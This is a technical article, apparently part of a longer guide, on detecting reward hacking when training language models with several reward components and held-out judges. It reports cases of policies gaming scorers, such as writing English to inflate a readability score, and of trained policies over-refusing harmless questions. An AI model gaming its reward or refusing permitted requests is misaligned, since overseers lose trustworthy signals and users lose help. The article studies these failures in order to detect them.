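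One of Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiments contains both kinds of evidence. They tried a variant of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation. Its correctness score ended higher than standard GRPO's, but its average accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, an outside benchmark, was slightly lower (29.3% against 30.2%). Its format score never rose during training, and none of its benchmark responses had the correct format, against 76% for standard GRPO. Only the format score predicted the benchmark result, although the broken format may itself have lowered accuracy.

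### Why a score can fall while training rewards it

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how closely GRPO's advantage follows each component of a summed reward. For two components with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ (after weighting) and correlation $c$ between them, their result gives

$$\text{Corr}(\text{component 1},\, \text{advantage}) = \frac{\sigma_1 + c\,\sigma_2}{\sigma}$$

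where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total. If the components are uncorrelated and their standard deviations are 1 and 5, the advantage correlates with the first at 0.20 and with the second at 0.98. Training then mostly ignores the first component, and its curve stalls. A larger weight would help in this case.

The numerator turns negative when $c$ is below $-\sigma_1/\sigma_2$, which is −0.2 in this example. Responses that do worse on the first component then tend to get higher advantages, so training lowers that component's score even though its weight in the reward is positive. A mild conflict with a component that varies more is enough to lower a head's score.

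A larger weight does not always resolve such a conflict. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained small reasoning models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens. The length score reached its maximum within about 100 steps, and correctness dipped during that time. Halving the weight on length changed the share of overlong answers on the AIME competition problems by at most about one percentage point. Giving the length reward only for correct answers had more effect. Combined with GDPO, this change raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on those problems from 53.1% to 57.7% and its share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

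A stall can also mean that updates are failing. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of responses with equal scores, so Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends checking the share of such groups before interpreting a flat reward. If most groups are tied and held-out accuracy is also flat, training has run out of signal. If few are tied, the improvement may not have shown up yet, since scores in Verma's runs trailed the model's ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps. A stall at the ceiling is expected, but it can hide other changes. Late in Liu and colleagues' GRPO run, the length score stayed nearly perfect while the longest response in each batch grew sharply. A pass-or-fail score averaged over hundreds of responses barely changes when a few run far over the limit.

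### Three reward models pulling against each other

An early study shows several of these patterns in one training run. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had people mark the errors in long answers to factual questions and trained three reward models on the marks. The relevance model (weight 0.3) penalized irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent parts of sentences. The factuality model (0.5) penalized sentences that were wrong or that the supplied reference passages did not support. The completeness model (0.3) scored the whole answer for missing information. The policy was T5-large, a small model by current standards.

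On a development set, factuality rose steadily throughout training. Relevance rose quickly for about 250 steps and then declined, while completeness fell at first and then rose. Wu and colleagues suggest that relevance works like precision and completeness like recall, because adding material from the passages fills gaps in an answer but also brings in irrelevant text. Later in training, the three scores settled into a balance.

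They then removed one reward model at a time from the reward and kept scoring with all three:

| Reward used in training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Overlap with reference answer | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 43.1 | 97 |
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 44.3 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 38.5 | 179 |
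| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 43.2 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 43.6 | 94 |

With all three models in the reward, the relevance score ended where it began. Without the relevance model, the score fell by half, so that model had been offsetting pressure from the other two. A flat curve can therefore mean that a component has no effect or that it is preventing a decline, and a second run without the component is needed to tell which.

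The run without the relevance model also had by far the highest completeness score, and its policy had learned to copy large parts of the passages. The high score may have been correct, since a copied passage does contain the missing information, but the answers were worse and overlapped less with the reference answers than the starting policy's answers did. Without the factuality model, the policy answered directly, ignored the passages and invented facts, and it had the highest relevance score. In both runs, the policy with the highest score for one attribute had become worse on another.

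In the full run, human judgments agreed with the heads. People who examined 200 test answers found far fewer factual errors than in the starting policy's answers and little or no change in relevance errors. They judged the new answers more complete in 23.0% of comparisons and less complete in 11.5%, with ties in the rest. Two of the rising scores in this run therefore reflected real gains, but Wu and colleagues needed the human evaluation to find that out. The factuality model, for instance, often made mistakes on sentences that heavily paraphrased the passages, so a policy could plausibly have raised its score partly by copying more.

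Changing the weight on relevance moved the relevance score in one direction and factuality and completeness in the other, as expected from the conflict between them. Lowering the weight from 0.3 to 0.2 reduced relevance on the test set from 0.513 to 0.425, while factuality rose from 0.816 to 0.860 and completeness from 0.139 to 0.241. Raising it to 0.4 had the opposite effect on all three. A falling score on one head therefore signals a trade-off, which the developers may have chosen deliberately.

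### Proxy points

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) asked how far each component of a reward can rise before further increases do harm. They trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, to write the next line in conversations from a dataset called DailyDialog. The reward had two components. The first, METEOR, measures how closely the words and phrasing match a person's actual reply. The second, the intent reward, came from a classifier that checked whether the model's reply had the same purpose as the person's, such as asking a question or giving information. The researchers used the average of several other automatic measures of wording and variety, none of which was in the reward, as a stand-in for true quality.

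Moskovitz and colleagues first trained on each of two rewards separately, without a KL penalty. In both cases, the evaluation score rose and then fell as the reward increased. They call the reward value at which the evaluation score peaks the proxy point. They then fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both rewards, and it peaked at different values from the two proxy points. They attribute the difference to the correlation between the rewards.

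An invented example shows how the points can differ. Let $x$ and $y$ be the increases in two heads' scores, and let true quality change by $4x + 4y - x^2 - y^2 - xy$. The last term makes the gain from raising both scores smaller than the sum of the gains from raising each alone, as might happen if both heads reward the same stock phrases. If a team trains on either head alone and the other score stays fixed, quality peaks when the trained head's score has risen by 2, where quality is up by 4. If the team raises both scores by 2, quality is still up by 4, so the second head has added nothing. The best combination is an increase of about 1.33 in each score, which raises quality by about 5.33. A safe limit for one head therefore stops being valid once another head is added to the reward.

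Moskovitz and colleagues used their proxy points as targets. Their best method adjusted the weights during training so that each reward reached its target and stayed there. Setting the targets 10% lower made the policy improve faster at first but level off at a lower evaluation score, and setting them 10% higher led to worse results. The points from the joint surface worked better than the separate ones.

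The reward curves don't show where these points are. The researchers needed about ten training runs to find them, using the outside measures to score the policy along the way. A later version of the method searched for them within a single run, but it also had to query the outside measures repeatedly, which the authors list as a weakness. The values apply only to two rewards and a small, old model, and the outside measures were themselves automatic. But the rise and fall match what Gao and colleagues found with much larger reward models.

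### Fifteen translation runs

The results in *MO-GRPO* allow a rough test of the asymmetry. Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese or Chinese. They optimized a translation accuracy score from BLEURT, a learned metric, and a readability score from a formula or model. GPT-4o-mini provided a third score, which was not used in the reward. It compared each trained model's translations with its base model's, considering both accuracy and readability, so a win rate of 50% means no change.

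Under standard GRPO, the readability score varied more than BLEURT and dominated training. The most extreme case was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model translating into Japanese. The readability formula penalizes difficult Japanese words, and the policy eventually avoided them by writing in English. One such output scored 0.99 for readability. Over the whole test set, Llama's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, BLEURT fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and the win rate was 35.6%. BLEURT also fell under GRPO for the other two base models, but their win rates were above 50%, so letting one component dominate did not always make the translations worse overall.

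The paper reports 15 trained models, covering three training methods and five combinations of base model and target language. Sorting them by whether BLEURT fell gives:

| BLEURT after training | Models | Average win rate | Models below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell | 7 | 44.7% | 4 |
| Stayed level or rose | 8 | 71.8% | 0 |

BLEURT fell for every model that the outside judge rated worse than its base, and for three that it rated better. The readability score rose for 14 of the 15 models and did not change for the other, so a rise did not separate better models from worse ones. The size of the increase was informative, but a large increase was a bad sign. In all five combinations, the method with the largest gain in readability had the lowest win rate.

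The evidence from the fifteen models is limited because all four failures came from Llama under two closely related methods, and the judge was a single language model. BLEURT rose slightly for four models, and the judge preferred all four to their base models. A rise in a score that a stronger component is pulling down may therefore deserve more trust than a rise in the dominant component, but four cases are too few to establish this.

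### When a fall is misleading

A score can also fall because the head is less accurate on responses unlike those it was trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why this becomes more likely as training goes on. A reward model trained on the starting policy's responses is the best available approximation of human judgment for those responses. Once the policy changes, different reward model parameters would generally fit its responses better, and collecting more data from the starting policy does not correct the mismatch.

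The prompts can cause the same problem. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of reasoning models, reports that prompts outside the reward model's range often made training unstable or led to collapse. The training prompts therefore came from the reward model's own dataset, excluding mathematics, which had lowered a competition benchmark score by 2% in early experiments. When Wu and colleagues compared their policy with ChatGPT, they similarly read ChatGPT's answers themselves instead of scoring them, because reward models trained on T5's answers might not generalize.

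The head can overrate or underrate unfamiliar responses. Training makes the overrated ones more common and the underrated ones rarer. Egashira and colleagues' policy, for example, learned to avoid a formatting mark that the checker wrongly rejected. A fall in score caused by underrating should therefore be brief, unless another component keeps pushing the policy toward unfamiliar responses or the prompts themselves are unfamiliar. If an earlier checkpoint also scores badly on the new prompts, the fall is due to the prompts rather than the policy.

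### An agent whose scores gave no warning

A score that doesn't fall is not reassuring either. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool, using a reward with five components. Correctness measured the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. Grounding measured how well the retrieved text supported the answer. Three penalties discouraged excessive searching, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. The reward was a weighted sum, so a response could earn reward from the four behavioral components whether or not its answer was right.

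Verma describes the behavioral scores as still climbing around step 1302, after accuracy had turned down. His own table dates the decline earlier:

| Step | Training score | Held-out questions answered exactly | Other observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | 26.8% | Grounding improving |
| 1000 | About 0.50 | 19.9% | Grounding about 88%, about one query per question |
| 1302 | Collapsed | Poor | Responses ran into the length limit |
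| 1416 | Collapsed again | Poor | Verma had doubled the length limit |

By step 1000, accuracy on held-out questions had already fallen by seven points. Only that measurement revealed the problem. The policy searched sparingly and its answers looked well supported, which would look like success on a training dashboard. The decline began at least 300 steps before the training score collapsed. Doubling the length limit did not prevent a second collapse, so Verma concluded that the structure of the reward was at fault.

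To remedy this, Verma multiplied the behavioral components by a gate, $f \cdot \text{sigmoid}(f)$, where $f$ is the correctness score. The gate is 0 for a wrong answer and 0.73 for a fully correct one. If good behavior adds 0.4, a wrong answer with good behavior scored 0.4 under the old sum but scores 0 with the gate, while a correct answer with the same behavior scores about 1.29. The policy has nothing to learn from under the gate if almost every answer is wrong, so Verma recommends it only once the model sometimes succeeds.

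These results come from one practitioner's runs on a small budget. Verma calculates that an evaluation with 36 questions has a margin of error of about 16 points, and one with 500 questions about 4 points. A seven-point drop is therefore convincing with 500 questions but could be noise with 36.

### Reading the component logs

Component logs show which score raised the total. *GPDPO* (2026), which proposes another way of combining rewards, reports average scores over the last 50 of 200 steps. Its method led an earlier one by 0.22 on correctness, 0.07 on format and 0.06 on length. With equal weights, correctness would account for 64% of the lead. The total score alone would not show whether the lead came mostly from correctness or from formatting.

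The logs can also show conflict between components before any average falls. *GD²PO* (2026) measures conflict as the share of responses that are above their group's average on one component and below it on another. On a tool-calling task, this rate changed differently across models during training. Conflict between helpfulness and safety persisted throughout. The rate needs a baseline because even unrelated components disagree by chance. If each component were independently as likely to be above average as below it, two components would conflict in 50% of responses and three in 75%. A falling rate is also ambiguous. *GPDPO* counts a component as neutral when the whole group ties on it, so the rate can drop simply because one score has reached its maximum.

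Problems of scale are the easiest to find. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three rewards in which the third supplies 91% of the variance of the total. Under Ichihara and colleagues' formula, the advantage in this example correlates with the third reward at 0.98 and with each of the others at 0.31. This calculation requires each response's scores, because the averages in a typical log do not show how components vary together within a group. Verma recommends saving every response, or a sample if there are too many, with each component's score and the version of the reward code.

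Removing an imbalance between reward components can help or hurt. Ichihara and colleagues and Liu and colleagues got better results by putting the components on a common scale. In Verma's search agent, the same step made results worse because correctness then counted for no more than the penalty for repeated queries. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal influence is wrong when some attributes matter more, and suggest adding weights after rescaling.

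None of these uses can show that an attribute improved. If every head rises, conflict is low and no component dominates, the policy may have improved on every attribute, or it may have found a feature that all the heads overrate. The second possibility is realistic, since longer answers alone could have raised most of ArmoRM's uncorrected ratings together. Telling these apart requires scoring each attribute again with an evaluator that training has not optimized against.

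## Separate evaluators for the same attributes

If the correctness head's score and a held-out correctness score rise together, either the policy's responses have become more correct or they have gained some feature that inflates both scores. If only the head's score rises, at least one scorer is inaccurate on the new responses, and the developers have to find out which.

### Running the comparison

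Each attribute needs its own second scorer, because a reward model that scores one attribute well may score another badly. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested open reward models by freezing each one and training a small classifier on its hidden state to predict labels for six attributes. No model ranked high on all six. RM-Gemma-2B reached 74.5% on correctness, ahead of two models with 13 billion parameters, but only 54.5% on harmlessness, close to chance for two labels. The classifier measures what information the hidden state contains rather than what the model's own score rewards, so the test can rule out a candidate but is not enough to approve one. A candidate should also have different training data and a different base model from the first scorer, since scorers with a common origin are more likely to share errors.

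Two scorers with the same label can measure different things. One harmlessness model may measure dangerous content and another politeness. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) describes a simple measure that can serve as a check. It scores the starting model's responses with two reward models and counts how often both put a pair of responses in the same order, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The paper applied this measure to models of different attributes, and found that harmlessness and helpfulness models agreed on only 26% of pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons between assistant responses. Two scorers of the same attribute should agree on well over half. If a candidate harmlessness evaluator agrees with the helpfulness head more often than with the harmlessness head, it is measuring the wrong thing.

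Very high agreement is a bad sign too. For normally distributed scores with correlation $c$, the expected share of pairs in the same order is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin c}{\pi}$$

The two scorers with independent errors in the earlier calculation had a correlation of 0.5, which means they agree on 67% of pairs. A candidate evaluator that agrees with the head on 95% of pairs is probably close to a copy of it.

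Raw scores from two reward models are not comparable. The usual training loss for reward models depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and zero has no fixed meaning. The starting model provides a common reference. If a scorer gives the starting model's responses an average of $m_0$ with standard deviation $s_0$, and gives those of checkpoint $t$ an average of $m_t$, its standardized change is

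$$z_t = \frac{m_t - m_0}{s_0}$$

With invented figures, a comparison after 400 steps might look like this:

| Attribute | Scorer | Average at start | Standard deviation at start | Average at step 400 | Standardized change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Optimized head | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.2 | +1.5 |
| Harmlessness | Held-out evaluator | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | −0.3 |
| Helpfulness | Optimized head | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.3 | +0.5 |
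| Helpfulness | Held-out evaluator | −1.0 | 1.5 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

The two scorers have moved in opposite directions on harmlessness, even though their raw averages at step 400 are close, at 2.2 and 2.4. They nearly agree on helpfulness. The helpfulness head is working, but the harmlessness head needs repair. A single overall evaluation that weighted both attributes equally would have risen by only 0.05, making it look as if the run had achieved nothing.

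*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives a real example from a system that rewrites an AI agent's prompt without changing its weights. Separate scores covered the agent's verdict on a contract clause, the text it quoted and its explanation. The optimizer added a preamble full of terms that the explanation judge favored. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

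Small gaps between standardized scores need caution, because dividing by the standard deviation shrinks real gains more for a noisier scorer. Suppose the true attribute and the head's error both have a standard deviation of 1, while the evaluator's error has a standard deviation of 2. Even without any exploitation, a true improvement of 1 appears as +0.71 on the head and +0.45 on the evaluator. This difference in noise can't make the two scores move in opposite directions.

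At regular intervals, the policy should generate responses to a fixed set of prompts, using the same settings each time, and both scorers should grade those responses. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) shows why the settings matter. It trained policies against judge models that accepted or rejected their answers. With one judge, acceptance of answers to 200 held-out problems rose from 0.57 to 0.91, but accuracy on those problems showed no detectable gain in any combination of policy and judge. Accuracy on the training samples rose in 11 of 12 combinations, but those samples included random variation, whereas the held-out answers used the most probable token at each step. When the researchers sampled answers to the held-out problems with the same variation, accuracy rose by 0.13 and 0.23 in the two main combinations. The policies had learned to give their usual answers more consistently,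 but those answers were no more accurate than before.

Averages can hide a small group of responses that exploit the reward head, so it helps to plot each response as a point, with the head's score on the horizontal axis and the evaluator's on the vertical. If the policy improves, the whole cloud moves up and to the right. If it learns one trick, a cluster may move toward the lower right while the other points stay in place, and the responses in that cluster are the ones to read first.

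### Refusals that only one scorer rewarded

Lee and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind. Their method, MAESTRO, trains a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to follow weights stated in the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." The reward is the weighted sum of scores from a harmlessness model and a helpfulness model, both built on GPT-2 and trained on HH-RLHF. After training MAESTRO and several competing methods, the researchers rescored all the existing responses with one new reward model per attribute.

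On HH-RLHF prompts, policies with most of the weight on harmlessness refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model used in training gave these refusals positive scores, and the held-out one gave them negative scores. The difference in sign proves little by itself, because zero is arbitrary. Lee and colleagues also found that the held-out scores for both helpfulness and harmlessness fell as the weight on harmlessness increased, which is better evidence. Some loss of helpfulness would be an ordinary trade-off, but harmlessness should have risen, so its fall suggests a problem with the harmlessness model used in training.

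The flaw affected every method that Lee and colleagues tested, so ranking the methods would not have exposed it. MAESTRO scored highest under both sets of scorers. A held-out comparison can therefore confirm which method is best and still show that all of them exploited the same reward head.

The problem did not appear on BeaverTails, a dataset whose prompts Lee and colleagues describe as genuinely harmful. Refusing such prompts is usually correct, so rewarding refusal does no damage there. They treat BeaverTails as the cleaner comparison between methods, which is reasonable for that purpose, but monitoring with only harmful prompts would have missed the problem completely. To detect excessive refusal, the fixed prompt set has to include questions that should be answered. Even in BeaverTails, at least one prompt is ambiguous. It asks which animals a person can hunt for fun, and MAESTRO refused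 to answer it when all the weight was on harmlessness.

Rewards-in-Context (RiC), a competing method, did much worse under the new scorers on both datasets. It fine-tunes the model on responses labeled with their actual rewards, so that a user can later request high rewards in the prompt. Lee and colleagues conclude that RiC had fitted the original reward models and not the attributes behind them. RiC uses supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, so a policy can evidently come to depend on a scorer just by training on its labels. The size of the drop is hard to judge because the held-out results appear only as a plot, and RiC was already among the weaker methods under the original scorers. On BeaverTails its average weighted reward was 0.83, against 1.32 for MAESTRO.

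### One held-out judge for three rewards

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, used a single overall judgment instead of one score per attribute. They trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer questions about images and to refuse risky ones. A model with 235 billion parameters, which had no role in training, received the image, the question, a risk label, a reference answer and the policy's response, and judged whether the response was reward hacking. One criterion was whether the policy had refused a question whose reference answer was a normal reply.

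Yao and colleagues define two rates. The reward hacking rate (RHR) is the share of the trained policy's responses that the judge labels as hacking. The newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR) is the same share among responses that earn more training reward than the starting model's response to the same prompt:

$$\text{RHR} = P(\text{hacking}), \qquad \text{NRFR} = P(\text{hacking} \mid r_{\text{trained}} > r_{\text{start}})$$

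Suppose 30 of 100 responses are hacking, and training raised the reward on 50 of the 100. If 20 of those 50 are hacking, RHR is 30% and NRFR is 40%, so training raised the reward disproportionately often on hacking responses.

They compared three rewards. The outcome-only reward looked at the risk label and at whether the policy refused. On ambiguous questions it gave 2 points for refusing and 0.5 for answering. The answer-aware reward removed that incentive and added credit for words that also appear in the reference answer. The evidence-aware reward added credit for naming things in the image and a penalty for words found neither in the reference nor in a list of the image's contents. On questions with clear risk labels, the reward hacking rates were:

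| Training reward | 2B model | 4B model | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Answer-aware | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Evidence-aware | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Adding ambiguous questions raised the 2B model's rates to 48.1%, 30.6% and 36.7%. NRFR exceeded RHR for the smallest and the largest model, under both the outcome-only and the answer-aware reward. This shows that reward gains were concentrated on failures. Yao and colleagues take it as proof that training creates new failures, but the starting model may have failed on the same prompts. Applying the hacking label to the starting model's responses as well would show whether it did.

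The same judge also rated the starting and trained models' responses from 0 to 10, and these ratings are stronger evidence that training did harm. Under the outcome-only reward, the average rating fell by 0.98 for the 2B model and by 0.64 for the 32B model. Under the answer-aware reward, it rose at every model size, by 0.01 to 0.48, but 26% to 42% of individual responses got worse.

The evidence-aware reward used more information than the answer-aware one but did slightly worse at all four sizes. Yao and colleagues explain that a policy can earn the extra credit by mentioning objects without reasoning about them. That is plausible, but each difference is only about as large as the sampling error on 320 test questions. Because the judge gave only a single label, they also had to compare separate training runs to infer which part of the reward was at fault. Separate evaluators for refusal,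 answer content and visual grounding could have located the problem within one run.

The judge was not fully independent of the rewards either. It was given the same reference answers that the answer-aware reward used for word matching, which may have made that reward look better than it was. In a further experiment on reading charts, the policy was trained with the 235-billion-parameter model as a judge, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. The same model measured that rate, so this result is not held-out.

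### Checking the evaluator

Yao and colleagues did not compare their judge with human labels, so its error rate is unknown. An evaluator that is not used in the reward can still incorrectly score the responses that training produces. Developers can check it by comparing its labels with human labels on a sample of responses. The sample should include responses from late checkpoints and exclude any used to tune the evaluator.

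A judge can match reference scores much more often on the sample used to tune it than on a larger set. Wahi adjusted a judge of code quality on 15 directories until 80% of its scores matched the reference scores exactly, but the same prompt matched only 51.9% on the full set of 54. If the 15 are part of the 54, the judge matched 12 of the 15 and 16 of the other 39, or 41%. No policy had trained against this judge, so exploitation can't explain the drop. Wahi attributes it to overfitting to the 15 directories, but the labels may have contributed, because engineers scored 15 directories and a model calibrated on their scores labeled the other 39. The 80% figure is also imprecise, since 12 matches out of 15 are compatible with a true rate from about 52% to 96%. Rewording the rubric did not help. The only change that raised agreement on the full set was asking the judge for its explanation before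 its score.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on factual questions, compared judges with human labels on 100 answers from before training and 100 from after it. Most of the judges agreed with people more often on the later answers, and the study's own judge reached 95% agreement. The paper's explanation is that trained models give more definite answers, which are easier to assess, so late responses are not always harder to judge.

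For a pass-or-fail judge, the direction of the remaining errors matters as much as their number. The judge's pass rate exceeds the true one by the share of false passes minus the share of false failures. With 95% agreement, the measured pass rate could be anywhere from five points too low to five points too high. *Beyond Reasoning* concludes that the gains after training were not reward hacking. This is convincing for large gains, but they could still be inflated by a few points. The same model also served as the training judge, so its errors are more likely to favor the policy.

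*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes a good way to validate a judge that scores on a scale. The researchers selected 150 responses from 11 models, covering a wide range of the judge's scores. Three people rated them without knowing the model, the training step or the judge's score. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.786 between the judge and the human ratings and 0.807 among the people. The judge rated some groups of responses as less harmful than people did, so the researchers used it to track changes rather than absolute levels. This works as long as the bias stays the same throughout training, which is another reason to compare early and late samples separately.

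Accuracy on a static test set is a weaker substitute. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped. They treated each model in turn as the ground truth and used it to score policies optimized against the others. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and its policy's score was 0.75 for best-of-$n$ sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Replacing the benchmark's responses with ones from the policy's starting model lowered the best-of-$n$ correlation to 0.64 and raised the PPO correlation to 0.65. Those responses came from before optimization, however. For PPO, the most informative tests compared a highly ranked response with a middling one, and Wen and colleagues attribute this to PPO moving the policy toward highly ranked responses. This supports testing on late checkpoints.

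Two reward models can be almost equally accurate and still train very different policies. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two judges that explain their preferences, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on three benchmarks. Reward rose steadily in training with either judge, but on outside tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Lai and colleagues then checked the judges' explanations against reference explanations. On one benchmark, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had a wrong or superficial reason, such as praising a bulleted list when the real difference was empathy, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. Comparing one pair of judges isn't enough to show that bad reasons caused the collapse, but checking an evaluator's explanations as well as its verdicts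 takes little extra work.

Huo and colleagues report a more favorable result. They trained ten reward models and used each to train a policy. The models' accuracy on an attribute correlated above 0.8 with the policies' win rates on that attribute. The ten models came from two base models and five amounts of training data, so they probably ranged from clearly weak to clearly strong, whereas Lai and colleagues' two judges were nearly tied. Static accuracy therefore seems to separate good scorers from bad ones but not to distinguish close competitors. *RewardBench 2* (2025) similarly calls benchmark accuracy necessary but not sufficient for successful training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights ranking mistakes by how much harm they do in training. This usually predicts results better than plain accuracy, though the correlation can still be weak.

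An evaluator's accuracy limits what its scores can show. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones did. It measured policy quality with separate evaluators for relevance, factuality and completeness. Those evaluators were 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9% accurate, hardly better than the experiment's best reward models (69%, 77% and 70%), so they cannot establish that the paradox is real, though it may be.

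Most of this evidence concerns scorers used as rewards. A model that fails as a reward may still work as a held-out monitor, because the policy is not trained to increase the monitor's scores. However, the monitor must still score the same unfamiliar responses.

### When the second scorer may be the wrong one

A gap between the reward head's score and the held-out evaluator's score does not by itself show which one is wrong. The held-out evaluator may be an older or smaller model, or it may inaccurately score a style that the policy has legitimately adopted, so being held out is not enough reason to prefer it.

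Reading the disputed responses usually shows which scorer has become less reliable. The developers pick the responses with the largest gaps between the standardized scores, hide the scores and the checkpoint, and ask readers to judge only the attribute being scored. They should do the same for the starting model, because the largest gaps tend to contain errors by both scorers at any stage of training. If readers side with the evaluator on 20 of 40 disputed responses at the start and on 32 of 40 late in training, the head has become less reliable. If the figure drops to 8 of 40, the evaluator is failing on the new responses and needs replacing. Including some responses on which the scorers agree can reveal errors they share.

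In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to play a customer whose messages lead a flight-booking agent to break its rules. During training, programs checked 16 of the 20 rules, and a language-model judge helped to check the other four. After a study with human labels, the researchers also scored every method with programs alone. The trained policies exposed violations of up to 60% of the rules under the original scoring and up to 55% under the new scoring. The difference is about one rule in 20, so the totals give little idea of which of the judge's verdicts were wrong.

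The reference can also be wrong. In one of Wahi's contract-review systems, a software error had marked a contract as compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission and lost points for it. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt to match the faulty label. Anyone who read the contract would have seen that the agent was right.

Sometimes readers find that the scores reflect different definitions of the attribute. For example, neither a refusal to discuss yogurt nor a plain answer contains anything harmful. If harmlessness means only the absence of harmful content, the two responses should score the same, so the training model was wrong to favor the refusal and the held-out model was wrong to penalize it for being unhelpful. If harmlessness also rules out refusing without reason, the held-out model was right and the training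 model was still wrong. Developers can therefore repair the training model at once, but they need to choose a definition before they rely on the held-out score.

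## A stronger judge as the gold standard

When two scorers of similar quality disagree, someone has to read the responses to find out which scorer is wrong. Many developers reduce that work by making the second scorer clearly better than the first. A cheap language model, the training judge, grades every response, and a stronger model periodically grades a sample against the same criteria. *MetaRubric* (2026), for example, uses GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini as the training judge and a panel of three stronger judges on separate test prompts.

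The stronger judge is reserved for testing because using it to grade every training response is expensive. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of grading responses to HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. Grading 1,000 responses cost $133 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with the open model Gemma 4 26B. One of their training runs produced 96,000 responses, which would cost about $12,800 to grade with Opus and $43 with Gemma. Having Opus grade only 1,000 test responses at each of five checkpoints would cost about $670.

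Both judges apply the same rubric to the same responses, so any gap between their scores must come from their verdicts, and developers can trace it to individual criteria. But neither score reflects anything the rubric leaves out.

### Counting the credits that a panel rejects

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini was the weak training judge, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the strong one. They compared both judges with the majority vote of a panel made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the starting model's responses, the weak judge agreed with the majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

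Their main measure, the exploitation rate, covers only the criteria that the policy has just begun to satisfy in the training judge's view. A credit is new if the training judge passes the criterion at this checkpoint but failed it at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. It is incorrect if all three panel members reject it. Let $N$ be 1 for a new credit and 0 otherwise, let $J$ be 1 when the whole panel rejects the criterion, and let $w$ be the criterion's weight. Then, summing over all criteria and test prompts,

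$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

An invented rubric with four criteria shows how it works:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, previous checkpoint | Training judge, now | Panel members who accept it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Fail | Pass | 3 |
| B | 3 | Fail | Pass | 0 |
| C | 2 | Fail | Pass | 1 |
| D | 4 | Pass | Pass | 0 |

The new credits are A, B and C, with a total weight of 10. Only B, which has a weight of 3, is incorrect, so the rate is 30%. If a majority of the panel could reject a credit, C would count too and the rate would be 50%, which is why Mahmoud and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds. D is also an error, but the judge was already making it before the last 25 steps.

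Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end of the medical run, almost two thirds of the newly earned credit was for criteria that the whole panel rejected. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% in medicine under the weak judge and rose by about 25 points.

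The share of new credits that are incorrect can rise even when exploitation is not speeding up. If 40 of 100 new credits are incorrect early in training and 40 of 60 are incorrect later, the rate rises from 40% to 67% only because real progress has slowed. The number of incorrect credits is therefore worth logging too. In these runs, the weak judge gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as the strong one.

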